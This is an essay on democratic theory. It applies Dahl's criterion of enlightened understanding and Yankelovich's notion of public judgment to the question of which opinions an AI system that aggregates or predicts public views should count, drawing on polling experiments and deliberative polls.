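# Enlightened understanding and public judgment as criteria for democratic input

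## Opinions, judgments and what an AI aggregator would count

Governments learn what the public thinks from elections, referendums, consultations and opinion polls, most of which count every answer equally, however much thought went into it. Democratic theorists and pollsters have long argued that some opinions, generally called considered judgments, are a better guide to collective decisions because the people who hold them have learned what the alternatives are and faced the drawbacks of each. This argument now has a new practical use because AI systems can collect, combine and even predict the views of very large numbers of people, and whoever builds one has to decide which views it should count.

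A poll on American health insurance shows how majority support for a policy can disappear when people hear about its possible drawbacks. In January 2019 KFF, a health policy research organisation, asked Americans about "Medicare-for-all", a plan to put everyone in the country on one government insurance programme. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2019) reported that 56 percent were in favour and 42 percent against. Support fell to 37 percent when people were told that taxes could rise, and to 26 percent when told that patients could face delays in getting care.

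In the same poll, support rose to 71 percent when people heard that the plan would guarantee health insurance as a right, so 37 percent was not necessarily the true figure. According to KFF's *Current and Historical Public Opinion on Medicare-for-All* (2026), two-thirds of the public now favour the plan, and support still moves drastically as people hear from its proponents and critics. Mentioning a cost does not always end majority support. The polling firm Data for Progress found 65 percent of voters in favour, and a majority of similar size after telling them that higher taxes would replace premiums, but also that everyone would have coverage and most out-of-pocket charges would go. Respondents in all these polls had little time to weigh what they heard, since they answered again after only a sentence or two.

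### Preference, opinion, judgment and interest

Four words that people use almost interchangeably have different meanings here, and a dispute over Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes, can illustrate each one. In 2025 Congress was considering a rule that would require many adults to document their work to stay on the programme.

A preference is a ranking of outcomes by what a person wants. A woman who would rather keep her health coverage than pay slightly less tax has a preference, even if she has no view on what the law should be.

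An opinion is a position on a public question, such as "people on Medicaid should have to work". In June 2025, 68 percent of Americans took that position when KFF asked them. Their answers were raw opinion, meaning what people say when asked, whether or not they have thought about it. KFF's *Clues From Polling About How Opinion Might Change* reports that about half of the supporters switched after hearing that most adults on Medicaid already work and might lose coverage over the paperwork, which left 64 percent of the public opposed. When opponents instead heard that a work requirement would save money that could help pay for covering poor children and people with disabilities, support rose to 79 percent.

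A judgment is an opinion that a person holds after learning the alternatives and weighing their drawbacks. Suppose a man knows about both the paperwork and the savings a rule would bring, has thought about who would bear the loss, and still favours it. On a survey, he ticks the same "support" box as a neighbour who gave the rule no thought, and the survey doesn't record how either of them reached his answer.

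An interest is what would make a person's life go better, whether or not they know it. A cashier on Medicaid whose shifts change every week has an interest in rules she can comply with, even if nobody has told her that a new form is coming.

People can hold opinions that conflict with their interests. According to KFF's *Working Medicaid Enrollees Value Work But Are Wary About Work Requirements*, 53 percent of enrollees under 65 who already had jobs supported the work rule. Support fell to a quarter once they heard about its trade-offs, including the risk of losing coverage because work hours are hard to document. Many of those who changed their minds had probably realized that the rule was against their interests, but some may have been thinking of other people's coverage. The quarter who still supported the rule were not necessarily confused, since a person can know that a rule might hurt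 her and still think it fair.

People's judgments can differ from their interests even when they know all the facts, and the two best-known criteria for good public opinion differ in which they emphasize. The political theorist Robert Dahl's enlightened understanding concerns people's opportunities to find out which choice would best serve their interests. The pollster Daniel Yankelovich's public judgment concerns whether people's opinions are stable and consistent, and whether they accept the consequences of those opinions.

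### Why raw answers can mislead

The classic evidence that people often answer survey questions without having a view comes from the political scientist Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). He drew on a study in which interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times over four years, about two years apart. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the ten expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin. Converse had no repeated interviews with politicians, but he estimated from voting records that about eighteen in twenty members of Congress would have kept their positions.

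The third interview provided evidence against the idea that people had gradually changed their minds. If they had, their answers from two years earlier should have predicted their latest answers better than those from four years earlier, but they did no better. Converse argued that only one plausible mixture of people could produce this pattern, a hard core whose views never change and a remainder whose answers vary at random from one interview to the next. The data fitted this model almost perfectly on one issue, the proper roles of government and private business in fields such as housing and electric power. The other issues came fairly close but would probably have failed a strict statistical test, which Converse attributed to a small third group who had really changed their minds.

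The model fits only roughly, but a simple example illustrates what it implies. Suppose that of twenty people, six hold a fixed view and fourteen answer by tossing a coin. Seven of the fourteen will give the same answer twice by luck, and with the six that makes thirteen, the figure Converse reported. At a third interview, three or four of the coin-tossers will still have given the same answer every time, and nobody can pick them out from the answers alone. Now suppose the six with fixed views favour a proposal by five to one. The other fourteen split evenly, so the poll shows a modest majority of twelve to eight even though the people who have a view are strongly in favour.

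Converse answered the objection that the questions were badly written by looking at people who had raised a particular controversy unprompted elsewhere in the interview. Their answers to the same questions on that subject were far more stable, nearly as stable as people's party loyalties, so the questions worked well enough for those who cared about the issue.

Public opinion as a whole can be stable even when individuals' answers are not. In *Is There Real Opinion Change?*, Smith examined 137 trends from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, over an average of fifteen years. About a third showed no significant change, and where opinion moved in a steady direction, it typically moved by about one percentage point a year. Random answers in opposite directions largely cancel out in a national total, so the total can stay the same for a decade even if many individuals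 would answer differently next time. This stability is enough for tracking the mood of a country, but it is much less reassuring for a system that is supposed to record what each person thinks.

Smith also looked at the 36 largest jumps in the survey's history. Events such as the Gulf War explained the largest group, but ten came from changes in the survey itself, mostly in which questions appeared next to each other. Changes in wording can also shift results, and the cleanest way to measure their effect is to split a sample at random and give each half a different version. DHM Research (2026), an opinion research firm, did this in September 2026 with 800 residents of Washington state. The state was about to vote on Initiative 645, a proposal to repeal a new 9.9 percent tax on income above $1 million. The official ballot text included a statement that repeal would reduce funding for public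 education and human services, and DHM showed the text to half the sample without that statement.

| | With the funding statement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Would keep the tax | 57% | 44% |
| Would repeal it | 35% | 40% |
| Undecided | 8% | 16% |

A lead of 22 points shrank to 4. Much of the difference came from people who were undecided without the statement, which fits Converse's view that many people have no settled opinion to report. The reasons people gave changed even more than their votes. Among people who would keep the tax, 44 percent of those who had seen the statement mentioned protecting school funding, compared with 2 percent of those who had not.

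The half who saw the statement had learned something relevant to the choice, but only one thing, and from one side. DHM Research also asked everyone about a version of the tax that the state could later extend to incomes of $100,000, and opponents outnumbered supporters by 46 percent to 41. A ballot text that raised that possibility might have moved opinion in the opposite direction from the funding statement. *Washington ‘Millionaires Tax’ is Upheld as Initiative 645 Fails* (Bramwell, 2026) reported that the repeal failed in November, but voters had seen the funding statement, so the result cannot show which wording came closer to what they would have thought with more time.

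Comparisons between separate polls are weaker evidence, though they are what newspaper readers usually get. In 2026 YouGov found that 56 percent of Britons wanted more defence spending. Ipsos' *Britons split on increased defence spending* (2026) put the figure at 37 percent, with a question that mentioned extra borrowing, higher taxes or less money for other services. The wording surely explains some of the gap, but perhaps not all of it, since Ipsos had itself recorded 48 percent two months earlier. YouGov's follow-up questions are more informative. Of the twelve ways it offered to find the money, only a higher tax rate on the very richest won majority support; 61 percent rejected a rise in the basic rate of income tax and 81 percent rejected cuts to the health service. Someone can consistently want more defence spending and want the rich to pay for it. Still, the 56 percent figure leaves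 out what respondents told YouGov about how to fund the increase.

### What an AI aggregator does

An AI aggregator collects, elicits or predicts many people's views and combines them into an input for public decisions. It can work in three modes. Suppose a state legislature wants to know what residents think of an income tax.

In the summarizing mode, the system works from what people have already said. The legislature gives it forty thousand written comments, and it returns the main positions, the reasons behind them and a rough share for each. The system cannot go back to a commenter and ask what she would give up. A comment written in a minute may look much the same as one that took two weeks, and residents who never wrote in do not appear at all.

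In the questioning mode, the system interviews people and records their answers. Unlike a printed questionnaire, it can explain a term, state a likely downside and check whether the person keeps the view (a test of acceptance of consequences), or ask the same question a month later. It also chooses its own wording. The Washington experiment depended on a single statement in a fixed text that a court had already argued over, whereas an interviewing system may compose thousands of different sentences for thousands of people, with nobody reviewing most of them.

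In the predicting mode, no resident needs to speak. The system estimates what each would say from a profile and perhaps some earlier answers, often using a persona agent, a language model instructed to answer as a person with that profile. Experiments can test how accurate these predictions are, but first we have to decide what the system is trying to predict. If the target is the answer a resident would give on the telephone tonight, Converse's model implies a limit on accuracy. In the group of twenty, even a perfect forecaster could expect to be right about only thirteen residents, the six with fixed views and half of the fourteen coin-tossers. If the target is what the resident would conclude after learning about the tax and thinking it over, the prediction should not be checked against tonight's answer.

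Real systems can mix the modes. One might interview a thousand residents, summarize what they said and use their answers to predict the views of the rest of the state. A legislator who receives the final percentage would need to know how much of it came from interviews and how much from predictions.

### Two citizens with the same answer

Imagine two voters in Washington before the ballot on Initiative 645. Ruth, a retired bookkeeper, spends a month considering whether to keep the tax. She reads about the state budget, argues with a brother-in-law who thinks the tax will drive businesses away, worries for a while that it will eventually apply to people like her, and decides to keep it. Dale, a delivery driver, has not thought about the tax at all. A model uses his age, job, party and answers to a few old surveys to estimate that he would also have decided to keep the tax if he had spent a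 month on the question as Ruth did. The aggregator records two answers in favour of keeping it.

Ruth's answer rests on reflection, learning and weighing that she actually did. Dale's rests on hypothetical reflection, which he could have done but didn't, and the model estimated its result. Even if the estimate is right, Dale would be surprised to learn that he had a view, whereas Ruth can say why she holds hers and what she is giving up for it, and if the school money never arrives she will know that she was relying on it. But Dale works long hours and never had a free month, so a count restricted to people who did the thinking would leave him out. The estimate at least allows something to be counted on his behalf. If it is wrong, though, he would struggle to object, because finding the mistake would take the month of thinking that the model was meant to spare him.

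Anyone who wants to use such a system must therefore settle two questions. The first is which criteria for considered judgment a machine can apply. Some look fairly easy to test, since a system can ask Ruth the same question again in six weeks, or point out a drawback of her view and record whether she wavers. It is harder to test whether she had a fair chance to find out where her interests lie, because that depends on her newspapers, schooling and free time as much as on anything she tells an interviewer. The second question is whether Dale must actually have reflected, or whether a correct account of what Dale would have concluded is enough. The questions are connected, because an accurate prediction could meet a criterion that is only about the content of a view, but no model, however good, could make Dale's answer meet a criterion about how the person came to hold it.

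## Dahl's criterion of enlightened understanding

Robert Dahl considered a fair chance to learn, like the right to vote, part of what makes a decision democratic. In *On Democracy*, Dahl (1998) asks readers to imagine drafting a constitution for a new association. The members overwhelmingly reject the option of leaving all important decisions to a few of the ablest and best-informed among them, even though it might save everyone else a lot of time. Their main speaker grants that some people may know more than others about an issue at a given moment, but argues that all members can learn what they need to know, so the constitution should treat them as equally qualified to take part.

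To treat members as political equals in this way, Dahl argues, a process for making decisions has to meet five criteria:

- Effective participation: before the association adopts a policy, all members have equal and effective opportunities to tell the others what they think it should be.
- Voting equality: all members have an equal and effective opportunity to vote, and every vote counts the same.
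- Enlightened understanding: within reasonable limits of time, all members have equal and effective opportunities to learn what the main alternatives are and what would probably follow from each.
- Control of the agenda: the members, and nobody else, decide which matters come up for decision, and they can reopen any policy.
- Inclusion: all or nearly all adult permanent residents have the rights that the other criteria imply.

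Dahl anticipates an objection to the criterion of enlightened understanding. If members are already equally qualified, they shouldn't need it, and if they are not, it is odd to write a constitution that assumes they are. Dahl replies that the constitution assumes only that members are equally qualified provided they have adequate opportunities to learn about the matters before them. The criterion is meant to ensure that they have those opportunities.

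Suppose a rowing club with thirty members votes on whether to sell its boathouse, and only the treasurer and two friends have seen the surveyor's report. Everyone may speak and has one vote, but only those three know what they are choosing between. They can probably steer the result just by deciding which parts of the report to mention.

Political equality rests on a moral judgment Dahl calls intrinsic equality, that we ought to regard every person's good as equal to anyone else's. Dahl does not think this is self-evident. He defends it partly because it fits most ethical and religious traditions, and partly out of prudence, since people who cannot count on controlling the government are safer if it has to give everyone's interests equal consideration. But intrinsic equality alone does not lead to democracy, because a kind and well-informed ruler could also give everyone's interests equal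 consideration. Dahl must also claim that ordinary adults are competent to govern themselves, which is only plausible if they have had a chance to learn.

Dahl says that no state has ever fully met the criteria and that none is likely to. The criteria are standards for measuring how far a real institution falls short, so a process can still be democratic if it meets one of them imperfectly.

### The 1989 wording, clause by clause

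Dahl (1989) gave the more exact version of the criterion in an earlier book, *Democracy and Its Critics*. He wrote that each citizen ought to have "adequate and equal opportunities for discovering and validating" the choice that "would best serve the citizen's interests", within the time that the need for a decision allows.

The word "adequate" sets a minimum. If nobody in the rowing club has seen the surveyor's report, the members have equal opportunities to understand the issue, but their vote is still a guess. The minimum is hard to specify. In *What Would Dahl Say?*, O'Flynn and Sood list some of what a person would need for an informed judgment, including the facts on every side, the evidence about whether each option would work, the effects on other people, what those people want and why, and what the community gives up by choosing one policy over another. The relevant facts for a single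 piece of legislation could number in the thousands, so an adequate opportunity has to mean less than access to all of them.

"Equal" adds a comparison between citizens. A country could give everyone a decent minimum and still fail the criterion if some people had far better access than others, for example if only subscribers to an expensive newspaper could get a clear summary of every bill.

"Opportunities" is probably the most important word in Dahl's criterion. Citizens must be able to learn, but they don't have to do so or pass a test before they vote. An electorate that had excellent opportunities to learn but didn't use them would meet the criterion despite being ignorant.

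"Discovering" implies that there is something to find out. The choice that would best serve a citizen may differ from the one she first favours, so recording her first answer does not show which choice is best for her. "Validating" implies that she can also check what she has found, by looking at the evidence for it or hearing an opponent's case against it. A leaflet that correctly told her which way to vote, without giving reasons, would spare her the work of discovering the right choice but would not let her validate it, because she could not tell it apart from a leaflet that was wrong.

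The time limit prevents people from using the criterion as an excuse to put off decisions forever. A town facing a rising river can't spend a year studying flood barriers. But the limit depends on how soon a decision is needed, so it doesn't justify unnecessary haste either. If the town council rushed through a vote on a new stadium in one evening, when it could have waited three months without losing anything, it couldn't use lack of time as a justification.

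### Preferences, interests and consequences

Dahl stated the criterion at least three times over two decades, starting with his 1979 essay "Procedural Democracy". Each version differs from the others in what citizens are supposed to find out.

| | Kind of opportunity | What citizens should be able to find out |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Adequate and equal | "what his or her preferences are on the matter to be decided" |
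| 1989 | Adequate and equal | The choice that "would best serve the citizen's interests" |
| 1998 | Equal and effective | "the relevant alternative policies and their likely consequences" |

Suppose the cashier on Medicaid whose shifts change every week supports a work requirement. Under the 1979 wording, she should have a chance to work out whether she really wants it. The 1989 wording is more demanding, because under it she should have a chance to find out whether the rule would be good for her. It allows for the possibility that she has a clear, sincere and settled preference for something that would make her lose her insurance. Under the 1998 wording, she should be able to learn what the options are and what each would probably do, and it is left to her to decide what to make of that information.

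The three versions are more similar than they appear. In the 1979 essay, Dahl also wanted procedures to help citizens understand means and ends, themselves and other people, which requires much more than introspection about preferences. The 1998 book is a short introduction for general readers and still defends democracy as a way for people to protect their interests, so Dahl may have simplified the criterion rather than changed his mind.

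The difference in wording matters to anyone checking whether an institution meets the criterion. An outsider can check the 1998 version by listing the alternatives in a dispute and their probable consequences, then seeing whether a briefing covers them. To check the 1989 version directly, the outsider would need to know each citizen's interests. O'Flynn and Sood quote the 1989 wording, but most of the evidence they use is about how many policy-relevant facts people learned, which is closer to the 1998 version. It would be difficult to test the 1989 version directly with survey data.

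### Interests without guardians

According to Dahl's 1989 book, something is in a person's interest if they would choose it with the fullest attainable understanding of what would result from that choice and from the most relevant alternatives. The cashier's interest is what she would pick if she understood, as well as anyone can, what her life would be like with the work rule and without it. This can differ from what she says she wants and from what an economist calculates would maximize her income. Philosophers have debated such definitions at length, partly because it is unclear whether there is always one thing a person would choose.

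This account keeps the person as the judge of her own good, but the judge is a hypothetical version of her. The real cashier might be wrong about what that version would choose, and a clever social worker who has seen hundreds of similar cases might guess better. It seems to follow that the social worker, or at least someone like them, should decide.

Dahl considers guardianship, or rule by those who know better, the main rival to democracy. The argument for it goes back to Plato. Its supporters can accept that everyone's good counts equally. They point out that adults often regret their own decisions and that we already trust doctors and pilots with our lives, and ask why government should be any different.

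Dahl replies that taking expert advice is different from giving up the final say, since a patient can accept her doctor's diagnosis and still decide whether to have the operation. He adds that the state can imprison people who disobey it, so handing it over to experts is a much bigger step than hiring an accountant. Much of governing is also not technical. Preserving a wilderness may put miners out of work, and scientific knowledge cannot settle how many jobs a forest is worth. Finally, even if some group did know best, it would also have to stay devoted to the public good once in power, and Dahl sees little reason in history to expect that.

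Some of these replies depend on the guardians' failings. If a guardian were known for certain to be wise and incorruptible, the point about corruption would lose its force. So would John Stuart Mill's warning, which Dahl endorses, that people's interests are safe only when they can stand up for those interests themselves. The point about trade-offs would also be weaker, at least if the guardian knew how each citizen would make them.

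Another of Dahl's arguments for democracy would hold even if guardians never made mistakes. He thinks people exercise moral responsibility when they decide according to principles they adopted after thinking through the alternatives and their consequences. They cannot be responsible for decisions they don't control. Even if a perfect guardian gave the cashier exactly the rule she would have chosen, she would not have made the choice herself. Dahl admits that few of us meet this standard most of the time, so it is better as a reason for leaving people in charge than as a test of whose opinion should count.

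Dahl can therefore say that citizens are fallible judges of their interests but should still have the final say. In the 1979 essay, he put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a particular adult is less qualified than others to judge their own interests. The response to ignorance is then to improve people's opportunities to learn, and the criterion of enlightened understanding specifies what those opportunities must be like.

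### The minipopulus

Giving everyone these opportunities on every issue is impossible in a large country, because there are too many issues and people have too little free time. Dahl therefore proposed the minipopulus, a randomly chosen body of citizens who would study a question on behalf of the rest. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, trace the idea to Dahl's *After the Revolution?* (1970) and quote the fuller version from 1989.

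In that version, perhaps a thousand people chosen by lot from all citizens would spend perhaps a year on one issue, meeting by telecommunications, and then announce their choices. Scholars and specialists would advise them, and they could hold hearings and commission research. One minipopulus might set the agenda, and others might each take up a major issue from it. Dahl meant their conclusions to inform legislatures, which would still pass the laws.

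Dahl made the bold claim that the verdict of a minipopulus would be the verdict of the whole citizen body, if that body could use the best available knowledge to decide which policies were most likely to achieve its ends. Only the thousand members would actually spend the year learning and arguing, so the verdict would be hypothetical for everyone else, a statement of what they would have decided with that knowledge.

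So a minipopulus does not give each citizen the opportunities that the criterion calls for. In a country with a hundred million adults, ten of these bodies a year would involve one adult in ten thousand. Everyone else would have had the same chance of being picked, and might have some good reports to read, but a chance of being picked is much less than an opportunity to learn.

It is also uncertain whether the verdict would match what the public would have decided. Spada and Peixoto distinguish two claims that people tend to conflate when they call such a body representative. The first is that its members start with the same views as the population. The second is that they finish with the views the population would have reached through a similar process, which is closer to Dahl's claim and much harder to establish.

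Size is one obstacle. In an OECD database of mini-publics (groups of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who meet to learn about and discuss an issue), half have 40 members or fewer, and only six have more than 800. If 60 percent of a population supports a policy, random samples of 40 will typically show between 45 and 75 percent support before any discussion. For samples of a thousand, the size Dahl proposed, the range is about 57 to 63 percent.

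Even in a minipopulus of a thousand people, the members' votes are not independent, because the members talk to each other. Statisticians can treat respondents in an ordinary survey as independent, but one persuasive speaker in a minipopulus might move a hundred votes. A second thousand, just as representative and with the same advisers, could reach a different verdict. Running several in parallel would show whether they agree. Spada and Peixoto suggest combining multiple independent mini-publics, but warn that this would be costly and technically difficult.

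The political theorist Cristina Lafont has a more basic objection, which Spada and Peixoto also discuss. Once the members have changed their minds, they no longer hold the views of the population they came from, so their decision can't represent what that population prefers. This rules out using the verdict as a measure of current opinion. Dahl did not use it that way, since the purpose of the year was to find out what a better-informed public would think. But the verdict can then conflict with what most people want, and they would be entitled to ask why they should defer to it. O'Flynn makes a related point in *Deliberative Polling*, where he argues that deliberative polls create a public that has never existed and probably never will.

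Dahl's claim also seems to treat the public's ends as fixed, since it concerns what the public would decide if it knew better how to achieve them. But people who spend a year listening to miners and conservationists might come to care more about one group or the other, even as they learn a lot about the economics of a forest. The final vote would not show how much of the change came from knowledge and how much from new priorities.

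### Three test cases

The criterion is easiest to apply when citizens lack any decent source of information. It becomes less clear when good information exists but people use it badly or unequally. Suppose Washington state had sent every voter a balanced, readable booklet about Initiative 645, the proposal to repeal its tax on high incomes.

Marcus puts the booklet in the recycling without opening it. He reads well and had the evening free, but he would rather watch basketball. The criterion is satisfied in his case, and his uninformed vote counts as much as anyone's. But if he had thrown it away because he was working double shifts, as Dale might have done, it would be hard to call the booklet an adequate opportunity. A record of who opened the booklet therefore can't be used to distinguish people who chose not to read it from people who lacked an adequate opportunity to.

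Patterns across many people can help show whether skipping briefing materials is purely a matter of taste. O'Flynn and Sood report that a fair number of participants in deliberative polls admit to not finishing the materials, and the true number is probably higher, since people like to seem conscientious. Women and better-educated participants read more. The close link with education suggests that taste isn't the only cause. O'Flynn and Sood think organizers should try to fix the problem, and suggest sessions with an instructor for people who won't read on their own.

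Elena reads a great deal about the tax, all of it from the repeal campaign. She could pass a test on the subject, and most of what she knows may be true. But she has not validated her conclusion, because she has never seen it challenged by someone who disagrees. If she had the booklet at home with the other side's case in it and didn't read it, she passed up an opportunity to validate her conclusion. If there had been no booklet and every newspaper and radio station in her town had supported repeal, she would not have had that opportunity, however much she read.

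Elena's case shows that handing out balanced materials may not be enough. According to O'Flynn and Sood, most of what people learn from balanced briefings suits the views they already hold. Discussion in small groups mostly corrects this, presumably because other people bring up the parts a reader skipped. Ruth's arguments with her brother-in-law may have improved her understanding more than another week of reading about the state budget would have.

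The hardest case is a booklet that goes to everyone but helps some readers more than others. Two neighbours, equally ignorant about the tax, each spend two hours with it. One has a degree and is used to reading tables of figures, and she comes away understanding the issue well. The other left school at sixteen and comes away understanding very little. They had the same booklet and made the same effort, so in a formal sense their opportunities were equal.

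Dahl's reason for having the criterion counts against that formal reading. Enlightened understanding is supposed to make it reasonable to treat citizens as equally qualified, and a booklet that only half of them can use does not make that reasonable. The 1998 phrase "equal and effective opportunities" fits this purpose better than the 1989 wording. But the criterion cannot require everyone to end up equally informed, because then the state would violate it if Marcus chose to watch basketball instead of informing himself. One way to respect both points is to call opportunities equal when people who make a similar effort can reach a similar understanding. This is still imprecise, since schooling affects how much effort people are willing to make, but it explains why the neighbour who left school early has a complaint and Marcus doesn't.

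### Deliberative polls judged by the criterion

A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people before and after they receive a balanced briefing, discuss the issue in groups and question experts, so it comes closer than most institutions to offering what Dahl had in mind. O'Flynn and Sood assessed these polls against all five of Dahl's criteria. On enlightened understanding, they found that the polls offer especially rich opportunities to learn and that participants learn a fair amount on average. The main problem is that some participants learn more than others.

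Education accounts for some of the inequality. Among people who arrive knowing little, the better educated learn more. This can affect a poll's result, because people who learn more also tend to change their opinions more. O'Flynn and Sood infer that less-educated participants probably change their minds less, which would mean that the opinion shift a poll reports comes disproportionately from the better educated.

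Chance accounts for some of the rest. Organizers usually assign people to small groups at random, and people in more knowledgeable groups, or groups with a wider range of views, learn more. People also bring private information, such as what happened when their child changed schools, and only their own group hears it. Random assignment is fair in that nobody rigs it, but two people who make the same effort can still leave with quite different levels of understanding because they were in different groups.

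Participants do about two-thirds of their learning of public information, including what is in the briefing materials, before the small groups meet. Mini-publics that provide no briefing materials are therefore likely to do badly by Dahl's criterion, even if their discussions are excellent. The figure covers only publicly available facts, so it doesn't show how much discussion contributes overall. It leaves out what people learn from each other's experience and whether they weighed what they knew. Participants may learn most of the facts by reading but correct their mistakes mostly in discussion.

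Discussion can also weaken participants' understanding. Nobody vets what participants tell each other, so a confident person with a wrong figure can mislead a whole group, and someone with a strong opinion may cast doubt on correct information or withhold it. O'Flynn and Sood think this probably happens, but found no evidence on how often.

Time is also short. They give the example of a group of twenty with five hours to discuss several issues, which leaves each person at most fifteen minutes (they put it at ten). They do not claim to know whether that is enough, but suggest that one could ask the participants, though the answer would depend on the issue and on how much people disagreed about it.

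Several of their recommendations follow from these findings. Organizers could balance each small group by knowledge and policy preferences, and give extra help, such as videos, to people who find the written materials difficult. O'Flynn and Sood say this help is meant to achieve equal learning, which goes beyond the equal opportunities that Dahl asked for, though the difference may not matter much in practice unless someone refuses the help.

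O'Flynn and Sood also suggest surveying participants repeatedly during the discussions. If opinions change quickly at first and then settle down, people may be getting close to what they would think if they were fully informed. They recognize, however, that opinions also settle down when everyone has heard the same one-sided case. *Deliberative Distortions*, a later study of twenty-one deliberative polls, describes the target as the attitudes people would hold with unlimited information and reflection. No survey can observe these attitudes, so researchers have to look for indirect signs of whether a group is getting nearer to them, such as whether the better-off members are pulling everyone else towards their own views.

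Participants in deliberative polls do not fully represent the public. On average, around three-quarters of those invited in O'Flynn and Sood's data did not attend, and those who did were typically more knowledgeable than those who stayed away. In a Greek poll, only about 12 percent of those invited took part. In Dahl's terms, these are failures of inclusion, but they also limit enlightened understanding, since the people who would gain most from a weekend of learning are less likely to attend.

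### What has to be actual

Dahl's criterion requires that citizens have actual opportunities to discover their interests. A government cannot meet it by showing that citizens would have learned a great deal if it had told them about a policy before the vote. Dahl defines the interests themselves hypothetically, however, by what a person would choose with a degree of understanding that hardly anyone reaches.

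The learning and weighing come between the two, and Dahl requires surprisingly little of either. Marcus did neither, yet the criterion is satisfied. On Dahl's account, Marcus's moral responsibility does depend on his own reflection, but Dahl offers responsibility as a reason to let people govern themselves, not as a condition for counting their votes.

Dale's complaint under Dahl's criterion is therefore that his long hours deny him the opportunity that Ruth had. He would have this complaint even if the prediction that he would have decided to keep the tax were accurate and a good guide to his interests as Dahl defines them. If he had been given a free month and had spent it fishing, he would have no complaint under this criterion, even though he would have reflected no more than he has now.

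The minipopulus is the part of Dahl's work that comes closest to letting an estimate replace citizens' own thinking. Even there, a thousand people have to do the thinking, and a legislature decides what to do with their verdict. Dahl's proposal leaves open whether a prediction could have any authority without those thousand people. One use the criterion suggests for a prediction about Dale is to show it to him before the vote, with the reasons behind it and the best case against it, and give him enough time to decide whether it is right.

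## Yankelovich's distinction between mass opinion and public judgment

Dahl's criterion concerns what citizens had a chance to learn, so Marcus's vote can meet it even though he threw the booklet away. Daniel Yankelovich cared more about the opinion itself and whether a politician could safely act on it. He was a pollster who, according to Mother Jones (1995), founded the research firm Yankelovich, Skelly and White in 1958 and later started the nonprofit Public Agenda with Cyrus Vance, a future secretary of state. By the time he wrote *Coming to Public Judgment* (1991), he had worked in polling for nearly forty years and thought that most published polls misled their readers.

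Yankelovich's book distinguishes mass opinion, which consists of "top-of-the-mind, offhand views", from public judgment, which consists of "thoughtful considered judgments" (quoted in Moore, 2011, *Three Schools of Thought on “Public Opinion” Measures*). He tells them apart by stability, consistency and acceptance of consequences.

Mass opinion is unstable and contradictory, and the people who hold it have not faced its consequences. In a talk reprinted as *Yankelovich Offers Perspectives On 14 Years Of Practice* (2004), Yankelovich describes these as structural flaws, which people repair as they move towards public judgment. For example, a man's support for national health insurance is stable if he would give the same answer next month, or to a slightly different question. It is consistent if it fits his other views, so that he doesn't also want the government to stay out of medicine. He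 accepts the plan's consequences if he knows that his taxes would rise and that he might wait longer for an operation, and he supports it anyway.

None of these marks is strong evidence of public judgment on its own. A person can give the same answer for thirty years because she has never thought about the question, and a zealot's views can be consistent. It is also easy to accept the consequences of a policy if other people will bear them.

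Pollsters normally report mass opinion and public judgment in the same way. Yankelovich asks his audience to imagine two polls that each find 70 percent support for something. One figure is solid, and true support is between 67 and 73 percent. The other might drop to 30 percent once people learn what they would have to give up, but readers can't tell this from the published number.

### Why information is not enough

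Yankelovich thinks the public has its own priorities and would often disagree with experts even if it knew as much as they do. Most experts attribute bad public opinion to a lack of knowledge. According to the Publishers Weekly review of his book *Coming to Public Judgment*, Yankelovich attacks the assumption that the public would agree with experts if it were equally informed.

He also thinks facts are a small part of what people need to reach a judgment. In the 2004 talk, he calls the role of information grossly overrated and blames the news media, whose business is supplying it. Managing Wholes' *The most serious problem of democracy today* reports, however, that supplying information works well enough when there are no hard choices to make. If a city changes its recycling day, residents only need to know the new day. If the city has to choose between a new school and a new clinic, a resident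 could know the exact price of both and still not know which she would rather go without.

This is why a poorly informed person can hold a public judgment. Wurf's review, also titled *Coming to Public Judgment*, gives the example of arms control, which people can value without knowing what a MIRV is (a missile carrying several warheads, each with its own target). Suppose a nurse who has never heard the term has thought about whether she would rather live with a treaty the other side might break or with an arms race. She has chosen the treaty and knows she might regret it. On Yankelovich's account, having weighed that choice and accepted its risks matters more than knowing the term.

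An engineer who designs warheads may not have reached public judgment about them. In *Science and the Public Process*, Yankelovich (1984) argued that scientists who were comfortable only with the technical side of the arms race could not take a full part in the debate, since it also involved geopolitics, ideology and emotion. In 2004 he criticized another kind of expert, Converse's ideal citizen, who, as Yankelovich understood him, has a coherent ideology and more or less deduces his positions from it. Yankelovich said this perfectly described the neoconservatives, very bright people whose deductions had led the country into a kind of disaster. Many neoconservatives would have replied that they had weighed the costs of their policies and accepted them, so the example reflects Yankelovich's politics as much as his theory.

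Public judgment, as Yankelovich describes it, still requires people to know what a choice would lead to, though not the general knowledge that surveys often test, such as the names of Supreme Court justices. In 1992, he noted that Americans believed they paid 70 to 80 percent of the cost of their health insurance, when they really paid 20 to 30 percent. Someone with that belief can't accept the cost of a reform, because she has the wrong cost in mind.

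### The seven stages

In *How Public Opinion Really Works*, a 1992 article for Fortune, Yankelovich describes how mass opinion turns into public judgment. He compares the process to biological growth and divides it into seven stages, which fall into three phases: consciousness raising, working through and resolution. His main example is the rising cost of health care, an important issue in that year's presidential election.

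| Phase | Stage | American opinion on health care in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness raising | 1. Dawning awareness | Most people knew that costs were soaring and that millions had no insurance. They blamed greed and waste. |
| | 2. Greater urgency | 79 percent believed the system was in crisis. |
| Working through | 3. Discovering the choices | People were starting to notice four options, including limits on malpractice awards and prepaid health plans. |
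| | 4. Wishful thinking | 91 percent agreed that everyone should have a right to care as good as a millionaire's. |
| | 5. Weighing the choices | Almost nothing had got this far. |
| Resolution | 6. Taking a stand intellectually | Nothing had got this far. |
| | 7. Making a responsible judgment morally and emotionally | Nothing had got this far. |

Consciousness raising is the part journalists do well. It leaves people alarmed and wanting someone to do something, but with little idea of what. In 1992, for example, people spoke glibly of copying the Canadian health care system without knowing what it was.

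Working through begins when people notice specific options. Politicians and experts usually supply these, and the public tends to consider whatever it is offered, even if better options exist. People then resist facing the trade-offs. In one poll that Yankelovich cites, 71 percent said insurance should pay for any treatment that would save a life, even if it cost $1 million. They were also worried about rising costs, but had not yet connected that worry to the coverage they wanted.

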